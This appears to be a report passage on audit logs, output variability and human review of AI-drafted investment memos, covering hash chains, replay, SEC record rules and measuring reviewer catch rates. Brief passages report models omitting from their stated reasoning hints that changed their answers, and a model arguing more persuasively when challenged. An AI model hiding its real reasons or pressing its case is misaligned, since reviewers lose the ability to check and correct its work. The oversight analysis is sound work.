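*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a general design with three layers, for capturing, storing and using the record. Small pieces of software attached to existing tools write an entry whenever something relevant happens. Some entries record technical events, such as a team evaluating a model, putting a new version into service or changing a prompt template. Others record human decisions. An approval authorises a model version or a wider use of it, a risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control, and an attestation states, for example, that an evaluation is complete. Each decision entry includes the name of the person who decided, the reason, the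 scope and the supporting documents.

The core fields in every entry include the time, the type of event, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment (the particular installation in use). An auditor can use the identifiers to find every event for one model among thousands of entries. An industry can add its own requirements, for instance that no system goes live without an earlier approval that covers it.

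The store is append-only, so software can add entries but not edit or delete them. The auditor's interface reads from the store and lets an auditor check that nobody has altered the trail, put the events for one system in order, compare two versions and export a selection as evidence. The system can also log each export to show who has looked at what.

This design tracks an AI system over its lifetime, so a firm that wants to track a memo has to add identifiers for the deal and the document version, and store the text. To protect privacy and save space, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that entries for everyday requests hold only hashes (short codes calculated from the text) and redacted summaries, and point to fuller logs with stricter access. For a memo, the fuller logs are essential because nobody can recover a lost draft from its hash.

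The three researchers have published working code for part of the design. They have not tested whether auditors who use it find more problems, leaving that to future research. They also warn that a trail records the order of events but not their causes. If a new prompt template came into use on Monday and the wrong EBITDA appeared on Tuesday, someone still has to find out whether the template caused the error.

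### What chained hashes reveal

Changing a single character of a text gives a completely different hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated from both the entry and the previous entry's hash. Ojewale and colleagues' code uses SHA-256, a standard method that produces 64-character hashes. A toy method with three digits shows the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry (in units of $0.1m), and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 1.

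| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt submits version 3, with an EBITDA of $14.0m | 140 | 7 × 1 + 140 = 147 | 147 |
| Reilly corrects EBITDA to $12.6m | 126 | 7 × 147 + 126 = 1,155 | 155 |
| Webb releases version 4, with a price of $40.3m | 403 | 7 × 155 + 403 = 1,488 | 488 |

Suppose someone later changes the $14.0m in Brandt's entry to $12.6m to hide the mistake. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 133, but the log has 147. If the culprit replaces 147 with 133, Reilly's hash no longer matches, because 7 × 133 + 126 ends in 057, not 155. If the culprit changes that hash too, Webb's no longer matches, because it now comes to 802.

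Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all three hashes and leave a consistent chain that ends in 802. They could also delete Webb's entry, since the two before it still form a valid chain. To detect either change, the auditor needs a copy of the original last hash kept outside the log. If the fund had emailed 488 to its accountants on the day of the release, the forger would have to change the accountants' copy too. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamping services and digital signatures for the same purpose.

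A chain that nobody has altered can still contain a false entry or lack an entry for something that happened. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested the effect of missing entries. Two small models carried out 48 runs of a reconciliation task, and Khatchadourian then deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from copies of the records. Repeated runs still agreed perfectly with each other, because the same calls were missing from each. The damaged records also passed a format check. A check for the tools that each task required caught only half of them. Comparing the records with a separate list, kept by the part of the software that ran the tools, caught all 48.

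A hash chain built on the shortened records would also have passed its check. A fund that can't build a second list could at least compare the number of model calls in its log with the number on the provider's bill.

### Replay and reconstruction

An auditor reconstructs a draft by reading what the model received and what it returned. Replaying the draft means running the system again under the same conditions and comparing the results. With most commercial models, replay can fail even when the record is accurate.

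A model usually chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable word. Some current models don't accept the setting, and even zero doesn't guarantee the same draft, because computers round their sums and the result can depend on the order of addition. With three digits of precision, 1,230 plus 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

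Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and that the number of requests, which the fund can't control, affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The resulting tiny numerical differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then be different.

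One way around this is to replay everything except the model. The software in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) looks for the step at which an agent went wrong. It reruns the ordinary program code but records the model's answer and treats it as an input. An auditor could check this way that the recorded answers, passed through the fund's own software, produce the saved draft. The documents have to stay fixed too, since a search of today's data room may return files that weren't there in March. Saved search results solve that problem only while the model makes the same searches.

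### How much the output varies

The most detailed recent measurements come from a study of regulatory documents for medical devices, *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. Suzuki (2026) sent the same 70 requests to seven commercial models, each through two services, five times a day on two days. Each request asked whether a set of documents met a requirement, and the model had to give a label, a reason and quotations. None of the 14 combinations of model and service returned identical output every time, and 12 changed their label on at least one request.

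The cited passages varied more than the labels. Claude Opus 5.5, used through Anthropic's service, changed its label on 11 of the 70 requests within one day but cited different passages on 23. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned varying output on 31 requests through Anthropic and only two through Amazon, so the log should name the service as well as the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels all day, then changed one or two the next day, so a firm that tests repeatability in a single afternoon may overestimate it.

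In a finance test, models also repeated their decisions more consistently than the work behind them. In July 2026, Khatchadourian had GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handle 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases three times. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs of a case gave its most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed its most common path, meaning the same tool calls with the same inputs and results. The lowest possible score with three runs is 33%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order each time and always referred the problem to a person. But one run searched for a slightly different term and found no history, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases.

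In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) attributed variation in output to model size. In tasks such as answering questions about banks' annual filings, with the temperature at zero, two small models gave identical output in all 16 runs, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5%. They concluded that financial firms should use small models for regulated work. But their experiment couldn't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of how the server ran it. Suzuki has since shown that changing only the server's software can determine whether a model's output is repeatable. All 350 outputs matched when the software protected against the effect of batch size, but the output varied on 58 of the 70 requests without that protection.

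Numerical forecasts may vary less when repeated. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variation came from differences between the responses, and little came from repeating the forecast. This is reassuring for research that averages thousands of forecasts, but a fund buying one company still needs to know which forecast went into its memo.

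### When the provider retires the model

The fund may own its stake for longer than the provider offers the model. According to Suzuki, providers retire models on a few months' notice, and some models have changed behaviour under the same name. Once a model has been retired or changed, nobody can rerun it to reproduce the draft, so a saved copy of its answer is the only direct evidence of what it wrote.

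A firm can avoid some of this by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. Suzuki built a complete system this way, from reading the documents to checking the quotations. It reproduced all 776 of its assessments exactly after interruptions, on other days and on another machine with the same type of processor, but 34 labels changed when it ran on a different type of processor. The firm would therefore have to keep the hardware as well as the files. Nobody outside Suzuki's company has repeated the experiment.

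A system that produces the same output from the same input is useful for testing changes as well as for audits. If the fund changes its prompt template and reruns last month's memos, every difference comes from the new template. With a commercial model, the fund would have to run each memo several times to tell the template's effect from ordinary variation. A repeatable system can still make the same mistake every time, such as using the wrong EBITDA.

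### The model's account of its own reasoning

Many systems also save the model's stated reasoning, which is text in which it works through a problem before answering or explains its answer afterwards. This text may not be a complete record of how the model reached its conclusion, because the model generates it in the same way as the memo and may leave out the deciding factor.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by putting hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better. For a memo, the hint might be a statement in the prompt that the partners already like the deal. The saved prompt would show that statement even if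 the model never mentioned it.

In Suzuki's results, Claude Opus 5.5 gave plausible reasons for opposite answers to the same question. It was asked whether a manufacturer had tested at least two blood glucose meters, with ten measurements per glucose level on each. Three of that day's five runs reached no decision. One of the others answered "Satisfied" and quoted a study that used ten meters. The other answered "Not satisfied" and quoted a different study from the same document, with two measurements per meter. An auditor with a record of only one of these two runs would find a real quotation and a sensible explanation, and no sign of the disagreement.

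Saved reasoning can also sway whoever checks the work. In *DFAH-Bench*, a checking model had to decide whether a bank's assistant could grant a referral offer that had expired. It approved the offer in 18 of 20 attempts when it saw the assistant's reasoning, and in 1 of 20 when it didn't. This was a single selected case, and a different checking model rejected the offer every time.

An auditor can still use stated reasoning as a lead. If the model wrote that it chose a multiple of 10 because of comparable deals, the auditor can look in the log for a search that returned such deals. If the log is complete and contains no such search, the explanation is unsupported. If the log does contain one, the model had the evidence available but may not have relied on it, just as it may not have relied on a source it cites correctly.

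### What American rules say about records

*GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, suggests that broker-dealers monitor prompts, responses and outputs. Its examples include keeping logs, tracking versions, having people review outputs and checking regularly for errors or bias. It also suggests that firms consider how to track what AI agents do and decide. According to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, the advice on monitoring is much more specific than the previous year's.

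None of this is a new legal duty. FINRA presents the list as things that firms "may want to consider", and *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* (GRC Report) confirms that FINRA's report creates no new rules. Ignoring the list would still be risky, because the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) expects FINRA to prioritize these areas in its 2026 examinations. FINRA also says that its existing rules, including those on supervision and record-keeping, apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

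The binding record-keeping requirements come mainly from two rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), both written long before language models.

| | Rule 204-2 | Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Investment advisers that have registered with the SEC, or should have | Broker-dealers |
| Records most relevant to a memo | Written communications sent or received about recommendations or advice, including proposed ones; a memorandum of each order to buy or sell a security, naming the person who recommended it | Communications sent or received about the firm's business, including internal memos, and any approvals of them |
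| How long | Generally five years from the end of the fiscal year of the last entry, the first two in the adviser's office | Three years for communications and six for ledgers and similar records, the first two in an easily accessible place |
| Electronic storage | The adviser must index the records, limit access and protect them from loss and alteration | The firm must use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change from which it can recreate the original |

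Rule 204-2 would apply to the fund's adviser if the adviser is registered, but many advisers to venture capital funds are exempt from registration, and so from the rule. Rule 17a-4 might apply to an investment bank that helps to sell the manufacturer. Five years may be too short for the fund's own purposes, since it could still own the stake after that.

Neither rule mentions prompts, model answers or discarded drafts, and how far these count as records is unsettled. When Brandt types a prompt about the manufacturer into a system run by an outside provider, the adviser has arguably sent a written communication about a proposed recommendation and received one back. One could also reasonably argue that she was using a tool, much like a spreadsheet. Rule 17a-4 expressly includes internal memos and Rule 204-2 does not, so Rule 17a-4 is easier to apply to drafts that circulate within a broker-dealer.

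How someone uses the text probably matters more than where it came from. An abandoned draft that only Brandt saw is a weak candidate for a record under either rule, while a model's summary that she pastes into an email to a client about the deal is a strong one. The firm should take legal advice and settle its policy before a dispute arises. Until then, it is safer to treat any prompt or output that contributed to a recommendation as a record.

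### Reasons to keep less

A complete log duplicates the contracts and accounts in the data room, possibly with weaker protection. The seller may also have required bidders to return or destroy its documents if the sale fell through. This is the best argument for keeping less, but the firm can address much of this concern by storing the documents separately and keeping only their hashes in the chain. It can then delete a file on schedule without breaking the chain. If the seller later produces its own copy, the firm can compare hashes to check whether it is the file that the model read.

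Lawyers worry about discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant records from the other. A log might contain a prompt such as "make the customer risk sound smaller", or an abandoned draft that advised against the deal. But without a log, the firm can't show that Reilly caught the wrong EBITDA, and the embarrassing material may well survive in somebody's email. The firm can generally delete old records under a fixed schedule once the required retention periods have passed. It has to stop deleting them as soon as it expects a lawsuit, because courts can penalise the destruction of evidence.

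Storage costs very little. At the volumes Luo and colleagues estimated, the source text for one draft takes up a little over a megabyte, so a hundred runs would need about 120 megabytes. Scanned files need more space. The larger expense is staff time spent setting access rights, applying the deletion schedule and searching the log when someone has a question.

Perhaps nobody will ever read the record. Ojewale and colleagues concede that a busy system can produce millions of entries, and that people need tools to summarise and search them. They also warn against using logs to justify surveillance of staff. An associate who expects a manager to read every prompt may use a private account instead, which leaves the firm with no record. Restricting access to named auditors, and logging each time they open the record, should make this less likely.

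The firm can also test the log. Once a quarter, someone from outside the deal team could pick a figure from an old memo and spend an hour tracing who or what first wrote it, which version of which file it came from, and who changed and approved it. If the log is missing any of this, the people who worked on the memo may still remember what happened, and the firm can fix the gap before the next deal.

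## Reviewing the draft by hand, and measuring what the review misses

The log for the manufacturer can show that Tom Reilly opened the audited accounts and corrected four figures, but not how many errors he missed. A fund that relies on his signature needs at least a rough idea of that number.

The reviewer is looking for rare errors. Luo and colleagues checked 77,272 claims from their memos against the companies' own filings. The filings contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the system, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. At those rates, a memo with 120 claims would have one or two contradicted claims. The real number of errors is probably higher, because the checking software couldn't confirm or contradict another 5% to 11% of the claims.

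Checking sentence after sentence that turns out to be right is tiring. Knowledge at Wharton describes research concluding that the pay needed to keep people checking properly rises sharply as a system's errors become rarer. A rational manager might then prefer a less reliable system because it keeps the staff engaged.

### How well people check a machine's work

A limited search found no experiment in which professionals reviewed model-written investment memos containing known errors. The available evidence comes from lending, accounting, medicine and teaching. In most of it, people judged a recommendation or a score, a much smaller task than reviewing a memo.

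Psychologists studied automation bias long before language models existed. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, and explained the bias as a problem of limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports their finding that people skip their own checks most often when they have a lot else to think about. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result, following wrong advice and missing problems that the machine didn't flag, such as a customer contract missing from the draft.

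Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision.

In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany decided whom to hire or lend to. An AI system made recommendations, which were fair for some participants and discriminatory for others. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases. They were willing to overrule the system, but they did so no more often when its recommendations were discriminatory.

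*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that resembles deal screening. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale for it. The rationales made evaluators rely more on the AI without improving their judgement, and may have led them to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. An investment memo is largely rationale of this kind, so a persuasive draft could have the same effect on a committee.

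More information doesn't necessarily help either. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) used the data company FactSet's 2023 launch of an AI platform to study how such tools change analysts' reports. The reports drew on 40% more distinct sources and covered 34% more topics, but forecast errors rose by 59%, especially among analysts with a heavy mental workload. This suggests that a longer list of sources is poor evidence of a better forecast, though the study didn't test whether anyone caught errors in a draft.

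Experience seems to help. In research by Choi and Xie, reported by Stanford GSB, senior accountants stepped in when an AI system's confidence dropped, while junior staff often accepted results even when the system had flagged them as uncertain. But the senior accountants were relying on a confidence signal, and Luo and colleagues point out that a generated memo doesn't provide one.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their judgement of whether the share was above 25% to match the AI's. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate when they occurred.

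*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that, in simple identification tasks, cadets at the US military academy had an 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice and members of the public had an 18.2% chance. These rates are fairly low, but the participants considered one answer at a time. Reilly has 120 claims to review, and nobody tells him which contain a judgement he ought to question.

People can also respond differently to the same mistake when it is labelled as an AI's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. About 1,300 teachers took part, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. When the score was too harsh, the unfairness left after their corrections was 22% larger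 under the AI label. An investment team may be similarly slow to challenge a cautious-looking figure from a model.

The most encouraging figure comes from *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, which reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But clinicians often know what happened in the appointment, whereas Reilly has never worked at the manufacturer. The paper also found that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

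Some reviewers trust AI too little. Gies Business (2026) describes experiments in which auditors defensively discounted good AI-based advice, apparently because it threatened their confidence in their own skills. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. If a fund only urges its reviewers to be more sceptical, they may therefore reject some correct analysis.

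Experiments may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their jobs. Reilly should do better than an online worker, but none of these studies gives a catch rate that a fund could apply to him.

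### From a first view to the opposite case

Reilly should write down his own view before he reads the memo's recommendations. To form that view, he needs the accounts and a factual description of the company, so Anna Brandt should put the recommendations in a separate file. His note might read, "No more than 9 times EBITDA. Worried about the largest customer." If he sees the memo's multiple of 10 first, he is likely to ask only whether it is unreasonable, which it isn't.

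This step, deciding before seeing the recommendation, has the best experimental support, though none of it comes from finance. Psychologists call it a cognitive forcing function, a device that makes people think before they accept advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested such devices on nutrition decisions, with some incorrect AI suggestions. According to *Trusting the Tool*, deciding first reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* still relied too much on AI after making a first estimate.

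More recent work has studied longer texts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged AI-written plans and drafts for five writing projects, three of which contained errors. The study compared several kinds of forcing prompt, and only some of the differences in over-reliance were statistically significant. A fund therefore shouldn't expect every checklist question to help.

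If Reilly's view matches the memo's, he should ask where each came from. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment mistakenly treated the AI's predictions as statistically independent of their own information. Reilly would make the same mistake if he formed his view from the management presentation and then took the memo's agreement as confirmation, since the model had read it too.

He then picks out the decisive claims, which are those where a plausible error would change the price or the recommendation. An error in EBITDA moves the price of the stake ten times as far as an equal error in net debt. Overstating revenue by $1.0m would not change the price, because the price depends on EBITDA, but the true growth rate would be 18.6% instead of 20.0%. The largest customer's right to leave is not part of the price calculation, but it could be a reason to refuse the deal. Suppose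 30 of the 120 claims are decisive.

He opens the source for each of these claims. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked briefs that sometimes contained a planted wrong figure. All 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews that hadn't looked up such a line. The reviewers were apparently language models, so the result is only suggestive about human reviewers. The planted figures could also be disproved with one lookup, which would not be true of the "adjusted EBITDA" of $14.0m in version 3.

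People check less when checking is inconvenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An evidence table that opens the right page with one click should therefore improve accuracy more than an instruction to be careful.

Asking the drafting model whether a claim is right is a poor substitute for checking the source. MIT Sloan reports on a study in which a model responded with more persuasion when consultants challenged its output. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, says this compromises the whole human-in-the-loop arrangement. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the study used GPT-4 from 2023 and that its business task may not have had a correct answer. Newer models may well back down more readily, but agreement from a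 model that backs down at every challenge isn't evidence either, so Reilly would still have to read the accounts.

Next he recalculates the key figures using inputs from the accounts. If he uses the memo's own inputs, he will reproduce its mistakes, as anyone who had multiplied the $14.0m by 10 would have done. Among the claims that Luo and colleagues' software marked as contradicted, wrong values made up 61% to 88% and wrong growth calculations 6% to 25%, depending on the system. Most of the benefit of recalculation should therefore come from looking up the inputs again. No trial seems to have measured how many errors reviewers catch this way, but the arithmetic itself is easy to get right.

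To find what the draft leaves out, Reilly has to work from the data room towards the memo. Before he reads the draft closely, he can list the topics a memo on this kind of company should cover, such as customer contracts, loan conditions, disputes and dealings with the owners' relatives. He then checks the data room's index against that list and searches the files for words such as "terminate", "excluding" and "one-off". A search for "terminate" would find the largest customer's 90-day notice period even if the memo doesn't mention the contract.

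Any statement that something is "not disclosed" is worth a separate search of the sources, because a reader would probably mistake a false one for caution. OpenAI's Codex, one of the four systems that Luo and colleagues tested, made 132 such statements about figures that were in its sources, about a third of its contradicted claims. In three sections of a memo on Home Depot, it reported comparable sales growth as not disclosed, although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%.

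Nobody appears to have tested this search routine on memos, so the evidence for it is mostly that omissions are hard to notice. Searching still deserves a large part of the review time. Checking the memo's 86 facts and calculated figures at two minutes each takes just under three hours, which leaves about seven hours of a ten-hour review for everything else.

Finally, Reilly or a colleague argues the opposite case in writing, using the same documents. The case against the manufacturer might be that last year's growth came from price rises, that the largest customer can leave in 90 days, and that the fund can't easily sell. The deal team then has to answer it. If a memo recommends refusing a deal, someone should argue for buying, because the rationales in Lane and colleagues' experiment may have encouraged wrong rejections.

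Support for this last step is indirect. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) shows that models evaluated the same financial information differently when only the wording changed between positive and negative. Some of the optimism in a draft that answers "why is this a good investment?" may therefore come from the question. Blount (2026), in *Auditing an AI Report and Verifying its Inferences*, recommends asking whether the question was neutral or steered the system towards a preferred result. An opposite case can reveal this bias, but a person who has to write one for every deal may start repeating the same few objections.

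### How many claims to check

A reviewer with too little time for every claim could check a random sample. Suppose that 3 of the 120 claims are wrong, which is 2.5%, somewhat above the rate at which filings contradicted Luo and colleagues' memos. If the reviewer checks 20 claims at random and always recognises an error, the chance of missing all three is

(100/120) × (99/119) × (98/118) = 0.58

The first fraction is the chance that the first error is among the 100 unchecked claims. If it is, the second error has a 99 in 119 chance of being among them too, and if both are, the third has a 98 in 118 chance.

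| Claims checked at random | Chance of missing all three errors | Chance of finding all three | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 42% | 1.4% | 0.75 |
| 60 | 12% | 12% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 58% | 2.5 |

Checking half the memo will probably turn up at least one of the three errors, but has only a 12% chance of finding them all. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking a 25% sample when a research tool extracts information directly from a paper, and checking every reference that a model generates from memory. In the table, checking a quarter of the memo (30 claims) misses all three errors 42% of the time. A sample that size is useful for estimating how good a drafting system is over many memos, but it is a weak basis for releasing one memo to a committee.

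Finding one error in a sample is a reason to check the rest of the memo, because errors tend to cluster. Codex's memos averaged 63 claims each, and 1.77% of all claims were contradicted. If each claim had the same independent chance of being wrong, about 68% of the memos would have contained at least one contradicted claim. Only 37% did, and those memos averaged three each. In the manufacturer's case, one wrong choice of EBITDA had produced four wrong figures.

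Using the same 30 checks on the decisive claims is much more effective. Suppose all three errors are among those claims, and the reviewer checks every claim but has only a 0.8 probability of recognising each error. The chance of missing all three falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But the chance of catching all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the reviewer misses at least one error 49% of the time.

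If a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each decisive error, the memo has only an even chance of being free of them after review. A single reviewer would need to catch each error more than 98% of the time to bring the chance that any survive below 5%. Adding a second reviewer who works independently and has the same 80% catch rate lowers that chance to about 12%, because an error survives only if both reviewers miss it.

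These calculations assume that all the errors are in the decisive group. This check would miss any error among the other 90 claims. That is acceptable if the reviewer chose the group well, since such an error shouldn't change the decision, but the reviewer chose it from a draft that may be missing something. Reilly avoided this problem by comparing all 86 facts and figures with the data room. For a memo that gets less time, a reviewer could check every decisive claim and a small random sample of the others to test the selection.

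### Planted errors and other measures

The 80% is an assumption, and a fund can replace it with a measurement. Someone outside the review copies a draft, makes a few claims false and keeps a list of the changes. The reviewer checks the copy without knowing which claims were changed, and the fund counts how many of them the reviewer finds. A closed deal is safest for this test. If the fund uses a live memo, someone has to confirm that every planted error is gone before the committee sees the memo.

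The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the drafting system makes, including wrong periods and missing caveats. In *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers caught 89% of planted figures that belonged to another company and so appeared twice in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. A test with only conspicuous errors would overstate how well reviewers catch real mistakes. Deleting the footnote about the manufacturer's one-off cost would be a harder and more useful test than changing an EBITDA of $12.6m to $126m.

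Some of the test drafts should contain no errors. The writing experiment described above included two clean projects, so its researchers could count how often people rejected good work as well as accepted bad work. A reviewer who marks half of all claims as doubtful will find most planted errors, but the deal team will soon stop taking the marks seriously.

A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. If Reilly finds 8 out of 10, his true catch rate could be between about 44% and 97%. If he finds 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. Few funds will test one reviewer that often, so it makes more sense to pool the whole team's results over a year and look for the kinds of error that people miss.

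The result also gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain in the draft. Suppose a reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted errors, along with 4 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 4 are 80% of the real errors, so the draft had 5 and 1 remains. If real errors are harder to find and the reviewer catches only half of them, the draft had 8 and 4 remain.

Reviewers should know that the fund plants errors, and they should get honest figures on how often the system is wrong. In *Counting the Bandages*, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When reviewers were told this rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Hearing the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but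 added an average of 135 minutes later, if each escaped error adds 600 minutes, as the experiment assumed.

A firm also has to be willing to act on a bad result. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the European Union's plans for regulating AI, argues that if tests show that human oversight fails to prevent harm, nobody should rely on it. If a fund's reviewers find only 3 of 10 planted errors, the remedy might be more time, a better evidence table or a different reviewer. Until the remedy has worked, the committee should know that a reviewer's signature gives little assurance that the analysis is free of errors.

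The override rate, the share of the model's claims or recommendations that reviewers change, is easier to collect because the edit history already records the changes. But a rate of 2% could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. The bankers and recruiters in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment had a high override rate and still didn't distinguish a fair system from a biased one. The rate is informative only if someone rechecks a sample of both the changed and the unchanged claims and counts how often the reviewer was right.

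The size of an edit doesn't show how much the correction matters. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians needed to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them, and that researchers commonly measured how much the final text differed from the draft. By that measure, rewriting a paragraph in a friendlier tone counts for more than changing $14.0m to $12.6m.

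Review time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too fast to be thorough. If the log shows that someone approved 86 facts and figures in 40 minutes, they spent an average of 28 seconds on each, which is not enough to open and read the source. Three hours would be enough, but the reviewer might have spent that time on something else. A record of which source pages the reviewer opened is better evidence, and most systems can keep one without extra work.

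Statements about diligence are even weaker evidence. In Hebbia's *7 in 10 Finance Teams Say AI Is Faster*, a survey by a company that sells AI to investment firms, 59% of finance teams said they manually recheck most or all outputs. In another survey, reported in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of executives said AI errors had reached the board or an outside audience. The figures don't conflict, because the surveys questioned different people. But a firm should count the errors found after approval as well as the hours its staff say they spend reviewing, although that count will always be too low because some errors are never found.

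### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Two people who review the same document separately can estimate how many errors they both missed, even if no errors were planted. Suppose they review a credit file that contains many errors. One reviewer finds 12, the other finds 9, and 6 are on both lists, so together they have found 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 different errors.

The second reviewer found 6 of the 12 errors on the first reviewer's list, which suggests a catch rate of one half. If the second reviewer's 9 errors are also half of all the errors in the file, there are 18 in total:

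estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both = 12 × 9 / 6 = 18

So about 3 errors remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark some fish, release them and count how many in the next catch have marks.

The estimate is reliable only if both people review the same version of the file, agree on what counts as an error, list only real errors, and work independently. If the second reviewer has seen the first one's notes, the lists will overlap more than they should and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if one reviewer is a lawyer who reads only the contracts and the other is an accountant who reads only the figures, because their lists will hardly overlap.

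The hardest assumption to satisfy is that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose the file contains 6 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Both reviewers find all the obvious errors, the first also finds 6 of the subtle ones, and the second finds 3. There is about a one-in-three chance that they find none of the same subtle errors. They would then have exactly the lists above and would estimate that 3 errors remained, when the real number was 11.

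The estimate leaves out errors that neither person could find, for example because the seller kept a document out of the data room, so it is safer to treat the 3 as a low estimate. Because the numbers are small, the estimate also changes a lot when the overlap changes by a single error. With 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be about 22, with between 5 and 6 still to find.

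Even so, the method is useful for deciding whether to continue. If two careful people each find about ten errors and have only two in common, the file needs a third reading, whatever the exact estimate. For a memo with 3 errors, the overlap would usually be too small to support any estimate, so a fund should reserve the method for long files or combine the results of many short ones. The second review is also useful apart from the estimate, because it finds more errors.

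### Why a profit doesn't validate the analysis

An error in a memo can go unnoticed if the deal makes money, so waiting for the results can't replace this review. Suppose Reilly had missed the wrong EBITDA and the fund had paid $45.9m for its stake. If the fund sold the stake five years later for $60.0m, it would make a profit of $14.1m, and the committee would probably remember the memo as a good one. At the correct price of $40.3m, the same sale would have made $19.7m, so the error would have cost the fund $5.6m.

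A good result can also come from a bad method. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in investment research, requires programs to use only information available at a given date. A program that uses later information can still match the expected answer, so people examine the program and its execution records separately from its results.

Even without such a fault, a profit is only weak evidence of sound analysis. Suppose a fund makes 100 deals, 80 based on sound analysis and 20 on flawed analysis, and that 70% of the sound group and 50% of the flawed group make money. Of the 66 profitable deals, 10 had flawed analysis, so learning that a deal was profitable would raise the chance that its analysis was sound from 80% to only 85%. Of the 34 deals that lost money, 24 had sound analysis, so a fund that judged its reviewers by losses would mostly criticise people who had done their work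 properly.

The fund could use public accounts or later sales to follow some of the companies it turned down, although the information would be patchy.

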